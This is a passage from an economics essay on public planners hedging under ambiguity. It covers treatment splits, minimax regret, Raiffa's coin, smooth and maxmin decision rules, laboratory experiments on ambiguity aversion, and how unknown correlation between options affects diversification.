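Splitting a treatment between patients who look the same to the planner also raises an ethical objection. Many people think the state should treat equals equally, and a split gives different treatments to people with the same claim.

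Manski replies by distinguishing two kinds of equality. A random split treats people equally *ex ante*, because everyone has the same chance of receiving each treatment, but unequally *ex post*, because they end up receiving different treatments. In x-pox, giving everyone the same treatment achieves both kinds of equality, and also equal outcomes, since everybody lives or everybody dies. An even split achieves only *ex ante* equality and guarantees that half the population dies.

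Democracies usually insist on *ex post* equality, for instance by requiring people with the same income and deductions to pay the same tax. But Manski lists exceptions, including random tax audits, jury service, the American lottery for immigrant visas and the draft lottery during the Vietnam War. These precedents only partly support splitting patients between treatments, because a visa lottery rations something scarce and a draft lottery spares most people a burden. A health agency with enough of both treatments has no such need to treat patients differently.

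Randomised clinical trials are a closer precedent. Medical ethics allows doctors to assign treatments at random when nobody can tell which is better, and minimax regret recommends a split in the same situation. But patients normally agree to take part in a trial, and a national treatment policy may not give them that choice.

Manski also suggests ways to make splits more acceptable. People might trade their assigned treatments, as firms trade emissions permits. Drug regulators now either approve a new drug or reject it, but they might instead limit how much of it a company can sell and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. A sales limit would avoid assigning patients by lottery, although it would not by itself give every patient the same chance of getting the drug.

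### Adaptive diversification

Minimax regret can also use the evidence that a split produces. Manski's *adaptive minimax-regret* rule applies the ordinary rule to each new group, using whatever the planner has learned from earlier ones. It does not give early patients or students a worse allocation for the benefit of later ones.

His example is a school district considering a summer programme to prepare students for high school. Under the existing curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in the four years after middle school. The average with the programme is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 4. The first group's share is therefore (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 per cent.

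A year later, the district finds that 90 per cent of students in the programme have completed their first grade. Their four-year average must now lie between 0.9 and 3.9, so the district raises the programme's share of the next group to 40 per cent. In Manski's scenario the programme turns out to be worth 3.1 grades, and the district expands it as the results come in.

| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share in the programme | Average grades completed by that group |
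|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.40 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.70 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 | 3.10 |

The rule would also phase out a bad programme. If 70, 60, 50 and 50 per cent of students completed a grade in the four successive years, the true average would be 2.3 grades. The share assigned to the programme would go from 32.5 per cent to 33, 30 and 10 per cent, and then to zero.

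The split lasts as long as the data leave the better option in doubt. Manski's example ignores statistical error, so the district is uncertain only about outcomes in the later school years. It keeps splitting until those results arrive, then puts everyone on the better option.

Under adaptive diversification, the planner draws participants from the whole population of interest, waits for the outcomes that matter, and adjusts the treatment shares in the meantime. Current trials for new drugs typically give the drug to two or three thousand people, however many patients might eventually use it, and often measure substitutes such as cholesterol because heart attacks take too long to observe. Regulators then keep the existing treatment unless a statistical test finds strong evidence against it.

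Learning alone does not justify shares this large. In a district with 100,000 students, a random group of 2,000 would estimate the programme's average with a standard error of at most 0.045 grades, which is precise enough to detect an advantage of 0.4 grades, as in Manski's scenario. A group of 32,500 would lower the standard error to about 0.011, but the reason to enrol the other 30,500 is to limit regret for the current students. If the programme might be harmful, a planner who cared only about gathering evidence would start with far fewer than 32,500 students.

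## Splitting, tossing a coin and whether hedging is reasonable

A planner who wants to hedge between two options could toss a coin instead of dividing the population. Everybody would then get whichever treatment the coin picks, so B's share would be either zero or one.

An ambiguity-averse planner may be indifferent between splitting the deployment and tossing a coin. In the two-model example, a fair coin gives everybody A or everybody B, so expected welfare is 7 if M1 is right (the average of 10 and 4) and 4.5 if M2 is right. An even split yields the same two figures, and when utility is linear the smooth rule depends only on them. A maxmin planner could use a coin that picks B with probability 8/11, which guarantees the same 5.64 in expectation as the maxmin split. The coin also has an ethical advantage, because everybody gets the same treatment.

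X-pox, in which treatment *b* works with probability 0.7 and treatment *a* with probability 0.3, shows what this comparison leaves out.

| Policy | Survival if *b* works | Survival if *a* works | Each patient's chance of survival | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody gets *b* | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Split, 70% on *b* | 70% | 30% | 58% | 0% |
| Coin with a 70% chance of *b* | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% | 58% | 42% |

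The split and the coin give each patient the same chance of survival, so a planner who values every life equally, and is cautious only because the 0.7 is a guess, is indifferent between them. But the coin makes extinction more likely than giving everybody *b* does. A planner who applies a concave function to the number of survivors will never toss the coin, because with it everybody lives or everybody dies. Its score is therefore a weighted average of the two all-in scores and cannot beat the better of them.

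People can quickly find out why they want to split by imagining a coin toss instead. Most would probably accept the split for x-pox but be appalled by tossing a coin. If so, their reason for splitting must depend partly on how many people die together, not only on the quality of the evidence.

### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin to argue against ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg's urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If 80 of the balls are red, the chance of winning is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2, or one half, and it is the same for every other mix. Tossing the coin therefore gives the player the same odds as the 50–50 urn, so it seems that nobody should pay extra to bet on the 50–50 urn.

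The usual reply is that the hedge lasts only until the coin lands. If it comes up heads, the player holds a bet on red from the unknown urn, which is the bet they disliked. They would then want to toss again, but the next toss would leave them no happier.

The same thing happens in the two-model example. With equal weights and a logarithmic φ, a fair coin between A and B is worth a sure 5.61 before the toss. After the toss, the planner has either all-in A, worth 4.47, or all-in B, worth 5.29, and in both cases would rather toss again. A planner who values the coin by averaging the scores of these two outcomes finds it worth only 4.86 and so prefers B outright. The coin is therefore a hedge only for a planner who judges the whole plan in advance and then sticks to it.

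A split avoids this difficulty because the fractions are fixed. A lottery may decide which patients get which treatment, but no later event gives every patient the same treatment.

Raiffa's argument also depends on an unusual feature of the urn, which is that exactly one of the two bets wins whichever ball is drawn. If A's welfare lies between 2 and 10 and B's between 4 and 7, with no link between them, both may do badly and tossing a coin cannot remove the ambiguity. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, warn that the symmetry of Ellsberg's urns tempts theorists to think that probabilities are easy to find. Someone who knows nothing about the climate might put a 50 per cent chance on warming of at least 4 degrees within ten years. By the same reasoning, they would put a 50 per cent chance on at least 5 degrees, but both can be right only if warming of between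 4 and 5 degrees is impossible.

### Two ambiguities that resolve separately

When two options are uncertain for unrelated reasons, mixing them reduces the ambiguity without removing it. Epstein disagreed with Klibanoff and colleagues about whether this reduction has any value. He raised the issue in a 2010 paper with a second thought experiment, separate from the one in which one urn determines the contents of another.

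Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, turned a version of it into a card game. A deck has five black cards and five red ones. Either one or four of the black cards are spades, and either one or four of the red cards are hearts. A separate draw settles each number. The player can bet on a spade, on a heart, or take a mixed bet in which a die roll decides which of the two bets counts.

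| Deck | Bet on a spade | Bet on a heart | Mixed bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 spades, 4 hearts | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 spades, 1 heart | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 spade, 4 hearts | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 1 spade, 1 heart | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A maxmin player looks only at the bottom row, where all three bets are equal. An α-maxmin player also looks at the top row, where they are equal too, so neither player gains anything from the mixed bet. A smooth player with a concave φ also considers the middle rows, where a single bet has either a 40 or a 10 per cent chance of winning and the mixed bet has a 25 per cent chance in both. With a logarithmic φ and equal weights on the four decks, a single bet is worth as much as a known 20 per cent chance of winning, and the mixed bet as much as a known 22.4 per cent chance.

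Epstein thought an ambiguity-averse person would naturally be indifferent, and criticized the smooth rule for not allowing this. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that the player is diversifying, like an investor who holds several shares with independent risks. Cubitt and colleagues compare the maxmin player to an investor so afraid of risk that they consider only the worst outcome. Such an investor sees no benefit in diversifying, because all the shares could still fail at once.

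The same question arises for a hospital with two new drugs, each of which might cure 30 or 80 per cent of patients, independently of the other. Splitting patients evenly between the drugs cures 80, 55 or 30 per cent. This makes the extremes less likely, but the worst case is still 30 per cent. A smooth planner who gives all four combinations equal weight splits the patients, whereas a maxmin planner is indifferent between splitting them and using one drug.

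### What people do

Cubitt and colleagues ran the card game with 97 students at Tilburg University, for a prize of €20. For each bet, they found to the nearest five cents the guaranteed sum that a student considered just as good.

They first identified who was ambiguity averse by comparing how each student valued two bets. A bet on any black card always has five chances in ten of winning, while a bet on "club or heart" has two, five or eight chances in ten. By this measure, 31 students were ambiguity averse, 50 were neutral and 16 were ambiguity seeking.

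They also ran a control version in which a single draw set both the number of spades and the number of hearts. The two numbers were always equal, so the mixed bet hedged nothing. If students liked the mixed bet simply because they enjoyed rolling dice, they would like it in this version too.

When the numbers were separate, the ambiguity-averse students valued the mixed bet at €1.06 more than the single bets on average. Of these 31 students, 21 valued it more, 3 equally and 7 less. In the control, the average difference was only €0.12. These results favour rules that give weight to cases between the best and the worst, such as the smooth rule, over maxmin and α-maxmin.

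The support is inconsistent. The smooth rule predicts that ambiguity-seeking students will avoid the mixed bet, but 9 of the 16 preferred it. Nearly half of the ambiguity-neutral students also valued the mixed bet differently from the single bets, which neither kind of rule predicts.

In a follow-up, Cubitt and colleagues told 86 other students the odds of every possible deck, so no ambiguity remained. Yet 20 of them still preferred the bet on black to the bet on "club or heart", and 16 preferred the reverse. Some of what looks like ambiguity aversion may therefore be discomfort with odds that come in two stages. However, these students did not value the mixed bet significantly more than in the control version, so the two-stage odds probably do not explain all of the hedging in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part at different times.

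Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, gave people a hedge that they had to notice for themselves. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and another held 100 green or yellow balls in an unknown mix. Players could win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. Before the bet took effect, they would see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn. They had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible pair of colours.

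If the two balls differ in colour, green-then-yellow is exactly as likely as yellow-then-green, whatever the mix. The order can therefore serve as Raiffa's coin, so the player doesn't need a separate one. Betting on green after one order and on yellow after the other wins half the time, while betting on white after both wins only 49 per cent of the time.

Even so, 17 of the 27 players bet on white in both cases, and one more made another choice that was worse than an available alternative for every uncertain mix. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who make such choices runs from 46 to 83 per cent. These choices are inconsistent with maxmin, the smooth rule and most other models of ambiguity aversion, under which no one picks an option when another is better in every state. When asked what they would have done without the preliminary draws,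 15 of the 17 said they would have bet on white, as in Ellsberg's original experiment. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore doubt that these models explain Ellsberg's findings either.

This seems to conflict with the result of the card game, in which most ambiguity-averse students valued a hedge. The order of events may explain the difference. The card players could buy a ready-made hedge in which the die roll came after the card. In the urn experiment, the random draws came first, and players seem to have judged each result separately, like someone deciding what to do after Raiffa's coin has landed.

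Raiffa's coin can also distort measurements of ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often pay participants for one randomly chosen decision, so someone who bets on red in one round and on black in another has already hedged. Dembo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which paying this way roughly halved the measured ambiguity aversion. The portfolio experiment that Dembo and colleagues analyse is less exposed to this problem, because participants could not foresee later prices and so could not easily coordinate their choices across rounds.

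That experiment recorded enough choices from each participant to test how well a theory fits their behaviour. Dembo and colleagues calculate how much of the budget a person would have to be wasting for the theory to hold. Only 20 of the 154 participants made choices that fitted any stable preference perfectly. Allowing for up to a tenth of the budget to be wasted, expected utility with equal probabilities fits 29 per cent of participants, while either a version of α-maxmin or a more general theory with a single set of probabilities fits 50 per cent. No theory that treats the two ambiguous securities alike and respects the known odds could fit more than 68 per cent.

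Ambiguity did not make people more erratic, since they chose about as consistently as the 168 participants in a matching experiment with known odds. The data cannot settle Epstein's dispute with Klibanoff and colleagues, because Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth rule. They left it out because its predictions depend jointly on the scale of utility and the shape of φ, which choices alone do not separate.

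In Schmidt (2019), *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, a player divides lottery tickets between an event and its opposite, a task that resembles dividing a deployment. Suppose there are 100 tickets. Each ticket on the event adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a prize if the event happens, and each ticket on its opposite adds 0.3 points if it does not. Putting 30 tickets on the event and 70 on its opposite gives a 21 per cent chance either way. A maxmin player who thinks the event has a probability between 20 and 40 per cent chooses this split, because putting everything on the event guarantees only a 14 per cent chance and putting everything on its opposite guarantees only 18 per cent.

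A player who holds a single probability has a reason to split only at one exact set of odds, so splitting at several different odds reveals ambiguity. In a small laboratory experiment, Schmidt found almost as much ambiguity for the stock exchange, and for another person's choice in a game, as for an Ellsberg urn. The reluctance people show with urns may therefore extend to more ordinary uncertainties.

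### A good reason or a mistake?

A planner can't learn what to do from these experiments alone, because they only describe what people do. They might still matter to a planner who wants to act on the public's attitudes, but about two thirds of the Tilburg students were neutral or ambiguity seeking, so there is no common attitude to adopt. And if ambiguity aversion is a mistake, the fact that many people make it is no reason to build it into policy.

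Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. They count a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after someone had explained what it involves. They argue that this explanation should cover what happens when news arrives between one decision and the next, so Savage's wish to keep his choices in Ellsberg's experiment is not enough to pass their test.

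Their main example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A maxmin player who thinks every mix is possible may bet on two colours. The player plans to bet on red and yellow, because that bet has a known two-thirds chance of winning, while a bet on black and yellow could have a chance as low as one third.

Now suppose the player bets on yellow first, learns whether the ball is yellow, and only then chooses the other colour. If the ball is not yellow, the probability that it is black is between one third and one, and the probability that it is red is between zero and two thirds. Black now has the better worst case, so the player switches to it. The player ends up with "black or yellow", the combination they rejected at the start.

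A player who does not foresee the switch might pay a small fee to choose later, and so pay for a combination that was available free. A player who foresees the switch can prevent it by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this refusal especially odd in someone whose caution came from a lack of information.

One defence, from Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, is to revise beliefs so that the original plan is preserved. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the player discards the mixes that would cause a switch, which here are those with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the player's beliefs then depend on earlier spending as well as on evidence. Suppose the prize is 10. If adding yellow to the bet costs 3, the player buys it and plans to choose red, but if it costs 4, the player does not buy it and plans to choose black.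 If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, the player faces the same choice with the same evidence in both cases, yet chooses differently because of money already spent.

A defender can answer that the player chose red as part of a plan. Red and yellow together had a known chance of winning, and switching to black midway gives that up. That is also the reason not to toss Raiffa's coin again. A player who can commit to a plan never needs to refuse free information, since the plan can ignore it. The charge of refusing information therefore applies to people who cannot trust themselves to carry out their plans. A health agency may be better placed than a gambler here, because it can publish a protocol that binds its successors. But they would have to follow the protocol even when their own assessment of the evidence favoured changing it.

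Gilboa and Marinacci defend ambiguity aversion by asking where a consistent planner's probabilities would come from. They describe a couple, John and Lisa, who enter their medical details into five online heart-disease risk calculators. The results range from 25 to 53 per cent for John and from 11 to 27 per cent for Lisa. Savage's axioms require them to settle on a probability but don't specify which one. Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational to admit that one does not know than to base important decisions on an arbitrary number. They say the same of central bankers setting monetary policy and of leaders considering military action.

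This is a good reason not to pretend to know the odds, but it does not show how cautious to be. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that the theories treat a person's attitude to ambiguity as a matter of taste, which is a particular problem for a public planner. In the two-model example, a planner with θ = 0.1 gives up 0.28 units of average welfare to reduce the disagreement between M1 and M2, and the patients who bear that loss could fairly ask for a better reason than the planner's unease.

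Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why ambiguity aversion feels sensible. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unclear odds often knows more about them or can influence them, so it is wise to be wary. They suggest that people carry this habit into laboratories where nobody can manipulate the odds. For a planner, it matters why evidence is missing. If a manufacturer decides which trials of its own drug to publish, gaps in the evidence are themselves a bad sign, and even an averaging planner should lower its estimate of the drug's expected welfare. If the gaps exist only because the disease is new, that argument for caution does not apply.

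Their criticism covers maxmin, the smooth rule and related theories, but they explicitly exclude minimax regret. It also does not apply to the planner who splits x-pox treatments because losing all of humanity is more than twice as bad as losing half. That planner maximises ordinary expected utility with a concave welfare function, so they never have a reason to refuse free information, and they can change the split in response to new evidence about the virus without departing from their original plan.

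## When the options fail together

In the two-model example, a split works as a hedge because A does well under the risk model where B does badly. Real options often do badly under the same model. Suppose two treatments block the same protein in a virus, and epidemiologists disagree about whether the virus can mutate to escape the block. A risk model that is bad for one treatment is then bad for the other, so dividing patients between them gives much less protection.

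Options are correlated in this sense if they tend to do badly under the same risk models. Outcomes for individual patients need not be correlated within a risk model. Both treatments could do badly if the pessimists are right, even if one patient's recovery on A were unrelated to another's on B under every risk model.

### How correlation changes the shares

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, derive an approximation to the smooth rule that makes the effect of correlation easy to calculate. For a planner with an exponential φ who is indifferent to chance within a risk model, it is

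score ≈ average welfare − (θ/2) × variance of expected welfare across risk models.

To derive it, write welfare under each risk model as the average m plus a deviation d. The planner values the allocation the same as a sure amount of

m − (1/θ) ln[average of exp(−θd)].

When θd is small, exp(−θd) is close to 1 − θd + θ²d²/2. The deviations average zero, so the middle term drops out and the average of exp(−θd) is about 1 + θ²V/2, where V is the variance. The logarithm of a number slightly above 1 is close to that number minus 1, so the sure amount is about m − θV/2. In the two-model example, all-in on A has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. With θ = 0.1, the approximate sure amount is 5.2, and the exact figure is 5.22.

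Now let A and B have the same variance, σ², across risk models, and let A have the higher average, by Δ. If ρ is the correlation between the two options, giving B a share x produces

variance = σ²[1 − 2(1 − ρ)x(1 − x)].

Moving a little more of the deployment to B costs Δ in average welfare per unit of share, and reduces the penalty for variance at a rate of θσ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 2x). Setting these equal gives

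A's share = 1/2 + Δ/(2θσ²(1 − ρ)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If the averages are equal, the planner splits evenly at any correlation below 1, and the split is worth θσ²(1 − ρ)/4 more than an all-in allocation. Correlation then affects how much the split is worth, but not the shares.

When A has a lead, correlation affects both. The table uses σ = 4, θ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5.

| Correlation between A and B | A's share | Gain over all-in on A |
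|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 0.69 or more | 1 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the gain from splitting shrinks faster than B's share. At a correlation of 0.5, B still gets almost a fifth of the deployment, but a fixed cost of 0.03 for supplying a second treatment would cancel the gain.

A planner needs to know why the options are correlated before using the formula. The quantity σ²(1 − ρ) is half the variance of the difference in welfare between A and B, so only disagreement about that difference affects the shares. Suppose ρ is 0 and the planner then learns that the epidemic's severity is uncertain. Severity changes welfare by the same amount under either treatment, and this change has a variance of 16 and is unrelated to the existing disagreement. Then σ² rises from 16 to 32 and ρ from 0 to 0.5, but A's share stays at 0.66. The table gives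 0.81 for a ρ of 0.5 because it keeps σ² at 16, which leaves less disagreement about the difference between A and B.

Unequal variances can make the planner choose a single option even when the averages are equal. If A's standard deviation is twice B's, the planner puts everything on B once the correlation ρ reaches 0.5. In general, the less variable option gets everything once ρ reaches the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

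### Adding a common failure to the example

With only two risk models, the correlation between the options' welfare must be 1 or −1 if each option's welfare differs between M1 and M2. In the original example it is −1. Adding a third model, M3, allows an intermediate correlation. Under M3, A yields 1 and B yields 0. The planner gives M3 a weight of 10 per cent, and M1 and M2 get 45 per cent each. Giving B a share x now yields 10 − 6x under M1, 2 + 5x under M2 and 1 − x under M3.

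Moving patients to B helps only if M2 is right. At the best split, the weighted gain under M2 equals the weighted losses under M1 and M3:

2.25 exp(−θ(2 + 5x)) = 2.7 exp(−θ(10 − 6x)) + 0.1 exp(−θ(1 − x)).

Each coefficient is a model's weight multiplied by the gain or loss per unit of share, such as 0.45 × 5 for M2.

| θ | B's share without M3 | B's share with M3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
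| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0 |

Without M3, a more cautious planner always chooses more of B, but when M3 is included, B's share peaks at about 0.61 and then falls, reaching zero when θ is about 3.1. A mildly cautious planner worries mainly about M2, under which A yields only 2 and adding B helps substantially. As caution increases, the planner's main worry becomes M3, under which every allocation is bad but A is slightly less bad than B.

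The slope of φ determines when the second worry outweighs the first. With everything on A, welfare is 2 under M2 and 1 under M3, so φ is steeper under M3 by a factor of exp(θ), which is 148 when θ is 5. Multiplying 148 by M3's weight of 0.1 and its loss of 1 gives 14.8. The corresponding figure for the gain under M2 is 2.25, so the planner gives B nothing.

Maxmin also puts the whole deployment in A. Welfare under M3 is 1 − x, the lowest of the three figures at every share, so the planner sets x to zero. Compared with the old maxmin split of 8/11 on B, this raises welfare under M3 from 0.27 to 1 but lowers it under M2 from 5.64 to 2, even though M2 has four and a half times the weight of M3.

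Minimax regret still gives B a share of 5/11. The best allocation under M3 gives everything to A, so giving B a share x causes a regret of x under M3. That is always smaller than the regret of 6x under M1, so M3 never determines the largest regret.

The split ends because A does slightly better than B in the common failure. If both yielded nothing under M3, moving patients between them would make no difference there, so the M3 term would drop out of the equation and the smooth planner would choose the same split as before. Maxmin would give no guidance, because every allocation would have a worst case of zero. If instead A yielded nothing and B yielded 1, a very cautious planner would put everything on B. The whole deployment can therefore depend on a one-unit difference in a catastrophe, which is probably the hardest part of the problem to estimate.

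This affects less cautious planners less. At θ = 0.1, M3 lowers B's share only from 0.56 to 0.50. Even at θ = 1, which the earlier calculations showed to be extremely cautious, B's share is 0.64 if M3's weight is 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

The mean–variance approximation misses most of this. M3 raises the correlation between A and B from −1 to only −0.33, which still looks like a good hedge. The version of the formula for unequal variances gives B a share of 0.52 at θ = 0.1, close to the exact answer, but 0.70 at θ = 1 and 0.71 at θ = 5, where the exact answers are 0.35 and zero. A surprisingly good result adds as much to the variance as an equally surprising bad one, so the formula gives little weight to how bad the worst cases are. The approximation is useful when the planner is mildly cautious or the risk models disagree only a little. A planner worried about a rare failure of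 both options should add that failure to the list and calculate the shares directly.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Planners often know less about how two options fail together than about how each performs alone. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (Deng and Pang, 2026) estimates the correlation between US insurers' underwriting results and stock market returns over successive eight-year periods. The 90 per cent confidence intervals typically extend about 0.23 on either side of the midpoint, and they often include zero. Eight years of data may therefore not be enough to show whether good years for insurance tend to be good or bad years for shares.

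The choice of split when ρ is unknown depends on the decision rule. Suppose that in the example with σ = 4, θ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the correlation is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9. The smooth rule averages over model weights, so a planner who follows it can use the average correlation of 0.45 and give A 78 per cent. A higher correlation makes any split riskier, so a planner who prepares for the worst correlation uses 0.9 and puts everything on A.

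That planner may go all-in even when the best estimate favours a split. In *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues suggest using a standard confidence interval as the range of possible correlations. If 30 observations give an estimate of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. Using the estimate would put 81 per cent in A, but this planner goes all-in because the upper end of the interval is past the all-in point of 0.69.

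Jiang and colleagues study an investor who knows the average return and variance of every stock, but not the correlations between stocks. Each possible set of correlations is a separate risk model. The investor also dislikes ordinary risk, can hold cash or sell stocks short, and judges each portfolio by its score under the worst set of correlations. The investor's choice depends on each stock's *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its return.

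With two stocks, the investor holds only the one with the higher Sharpe ratio exactly when the range of possible correlations includes the lower ratio divided by the higher one. If the ratios are 0.5 and 0.3, the investor does this when the range includes 0.6.

| Possible correlations | Worst case | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Buy both |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.6 | Buy the first only |
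| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 | Buy the first, sell the second short |

If the correlation were known to be 0.6, the investor would hold only the first stock, because the second would add no return beyond what its correlation with the first accounts for. The value of that portfolio does not depend on the correlation, so it is the same across the whole range. Every other portfolio does worse than this if the correlation is 0.6, so none can have a better worst case.

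A stock's *alpha* is the part of its average return that its correlation with another asset does not account for. Maccheroni and colleagues analyse a portfolio of a safe asset, a risky asset with known odds and an ambiguous asset. The investor buys the ambiguous asset if its alpha relative to the risky one is positive and sells it short if the alpha is negative. Greater ambiguity aversion shrinks the position in both cases. In the example with two stocks, the second has a positive alpha if the correlation is below 0.6 and a negative alpha if it is above. An investor who thinks the correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 doesn't know whether to buy or sell short, and the worst-case rule recommends doing neither.

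This investor also often keeps the same allocation when new information arrives. With correlations between 0.2 and 0.7 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 for the first stock, the investor puts nothing in the second stock whether its Sharpe ratio is 0.1 or 0.35. Jiang and colleagues call this inertia.

An investor may leave out a stock even if it is the best one available. Suppose two stocks each have a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, and the investor knows that their returns are uncorrelated. A third has a ratio of 0.4, and its correlation with each of the other two is the same but known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.7. A condition Jiang and colleagues derive for this case implies that the investor buys only the first two. Together they have a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, which the investor can rely on because their correlation is known. By the same reasoning, a health agency might prefer two mediocre treatments that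 work in clearly different ways to a better one that might share its weaknesses with both.

Under the smooth rule, concentration and inertia generally disappear. In the example with ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, a smooth investor leaves out the second stock only if the possible correlations, weighted by how likely they are, average exactly 0.6. Jiang and colleagues count this against the smooth rule because they want to explain why households own so few stocks. They cite a 1991 to 1996 sample in which most individual investors held fewer than ten. They also list other explanations, such as the cost of gathering information and a taste for stocks that might pay off enormously. Under the smooth rule, a small change in the evidence produces a small change in the split, which is probably an advantage for a planner who wants good advice.

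Pham, Wei and Zhou (2018), in *Portfolio diversification and model uncertainty*, extend the worst-case analysis to an investor who trades continuously and is unsure about average returns as well as correlations. If any correlation is possible, the investor holds only the risky asset with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio, or no risky asset if average returns are too uncertain. They also describe a study by Liu and Zeng in which an investor unsure about correlations chose among 100 large American stocks and held 17 on average, so realistic uncertainty need not reduce the portfolio to a single asset.

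In the main case that Pham and colleagues solve, uncertainty about average returns makes the investor hold more cash but keep the risky assets in the same proportions, while uncertainty about correlations changes those proportions. A health agency that must treat everybody has no equivalent of cash, so its only decision is what proportion of people should get each treatment.

### Reducing exposure to an unknown correlation

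An even split is the most exposed to a mistake about the correlation, because the effect of ρ on the score is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. In the example with σ = 4 and θ = 0.1, an even split scores 0.2 less if ρ turns out to be 0.5 instead of 0. An 81–19 split scores 0.12 less, and the score of an all-in allocation does not change.

Deng and Pang call this sensitivity *diversification fragility*. Their insurer chooses how much insurance to sell and how much to invest in shares, and prepares for the worst correlation between the two. The sensitivity is proportional to the amount of insurance multiplied by the size of the investment. They prove that as the range of correlations widens around a fixed midpoint, this product falls until it reaches zero. Further uncertainty about the correlation then has no effect, because the insurer is no longer exposed to it.

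Which activity the insurer cuts depends on the market. In their main numerical example, the midpoint is zero and the insurer covers 48 per cent of the market when the correlation is known. If the correlation could be off by 0.23 in either direction, their formulas give 47 per cent coverage and 59 per cent less investment in shares. If it could be off by 0.38, the insurer stops investing in shares. In a second example, the customers are much less risk averse and will pay little for insurance. The insurer stops selling insurance instead, and its investment in shares dips slightly before returning to the original level.

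In the share formula, the option with the lower average gets a smaller share as ρ rises, whether or not it is the less familiar one. So a planner who learns that A and B might fail together should not assume that the less familiar option must be dropped.

Adding more correlated options reduces the variance only up to a point. If each option has a variance of 16 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, an even split has a variance of 12 with two options and 8.8 with ten, and it stays above 8 however many are added.

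### An experiment on unknown correlation

In *Ambiguous Correlation*, Epstein and Halevy (2017) tested whether people dislike not knowing how two uncertain things are related. Two urns each held two balls, which could be red or black. Players knew nothing else about the urns or any connection between them. The experimenter drew one ball from each urn, and players could bet on the colour of a single ball, on the two balls having the same colour, or on their having different colours.

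Only the last two bets depend on how the urns are related. Someone who dislikes that uncertainty may prefer a bet on red from one urn to a bet on "same", and a bet on black from that urn to a bet on "different". As with Ellsberg's urns, no single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the chances of red and black must add up to one, as must those of "same" and "different".

Most of the bets paid $25. To test whether a preference was strict, Epstein and Halevy repeated each choice with the prize raised to $26 for one bet and then for the other. A player who still chose the $25 bet over the $26 one strictly preferred it. A separate group of players compared each bet with a list of sure amounts. Before anyone answered, the experimenters chose which question would count and sealed the choice in an envelope, to stop players from hedging across questions.

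| Preference that no probabilities can explain | Direct choices (129 people) | Sure amounts (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| For the bets on one urn | 19% | 34% |
| For the bets on both urns | 8% | 24% |
| For a known 50–50 urn over an unknown one | 47% | 41% |

Aversion to an unknown relationship was therefore real but less common than the aversion Ellsberg described, and a fair number of people had the opposite preference. The first two rows probably understate how many people care about the relationship. All four bets are ambiguous, so a player who disliked an unknown mix and an unknown relationship equally would look indifferent. Another 26 per cent of the players who made direct choices behaved as though the urns were probably alike or probably different, behaviour that ordinary probabilities can explain.

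The two aversions only partly overlapped. In the direct-choice group, 35 people had preferences about one urn or two that were inconsistent with any probabilities, and 20 of them also had such preferences in Ellsberg's problem. The link was statistically significant in the group that used sure amounts but not in the direct-choice group. A planner therefore can't safely use a measure of caution about one option's performance as a measure of caution about how two options are related.

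Most ambiguity-averse students in Cubitt and colleagues' card game valued a mixed bet, but they knew that separate draws had determined the numbers of spades and hearts. Epstein and Halevy's players had no such information, and a mixture is a less dependable hedge without it.

Epstein and Halevy point out that a common type of model cannot explain why someone who prefers a known 50–50 urn to an unknown one would also prefer a bet on one unknown urn to a bet that draws from two unknown urns match. In such models, both urns have the same unknown proportion of red balls, p. The chance of drawing the same colour twice is then p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half for every p (0.68 when p is 0.8, for example). A person who dislikes unknown mixes should therefore like a bet on "same" at least as much as a bet on the 50–50 urn, and more than a bet on red from one unknown urn.

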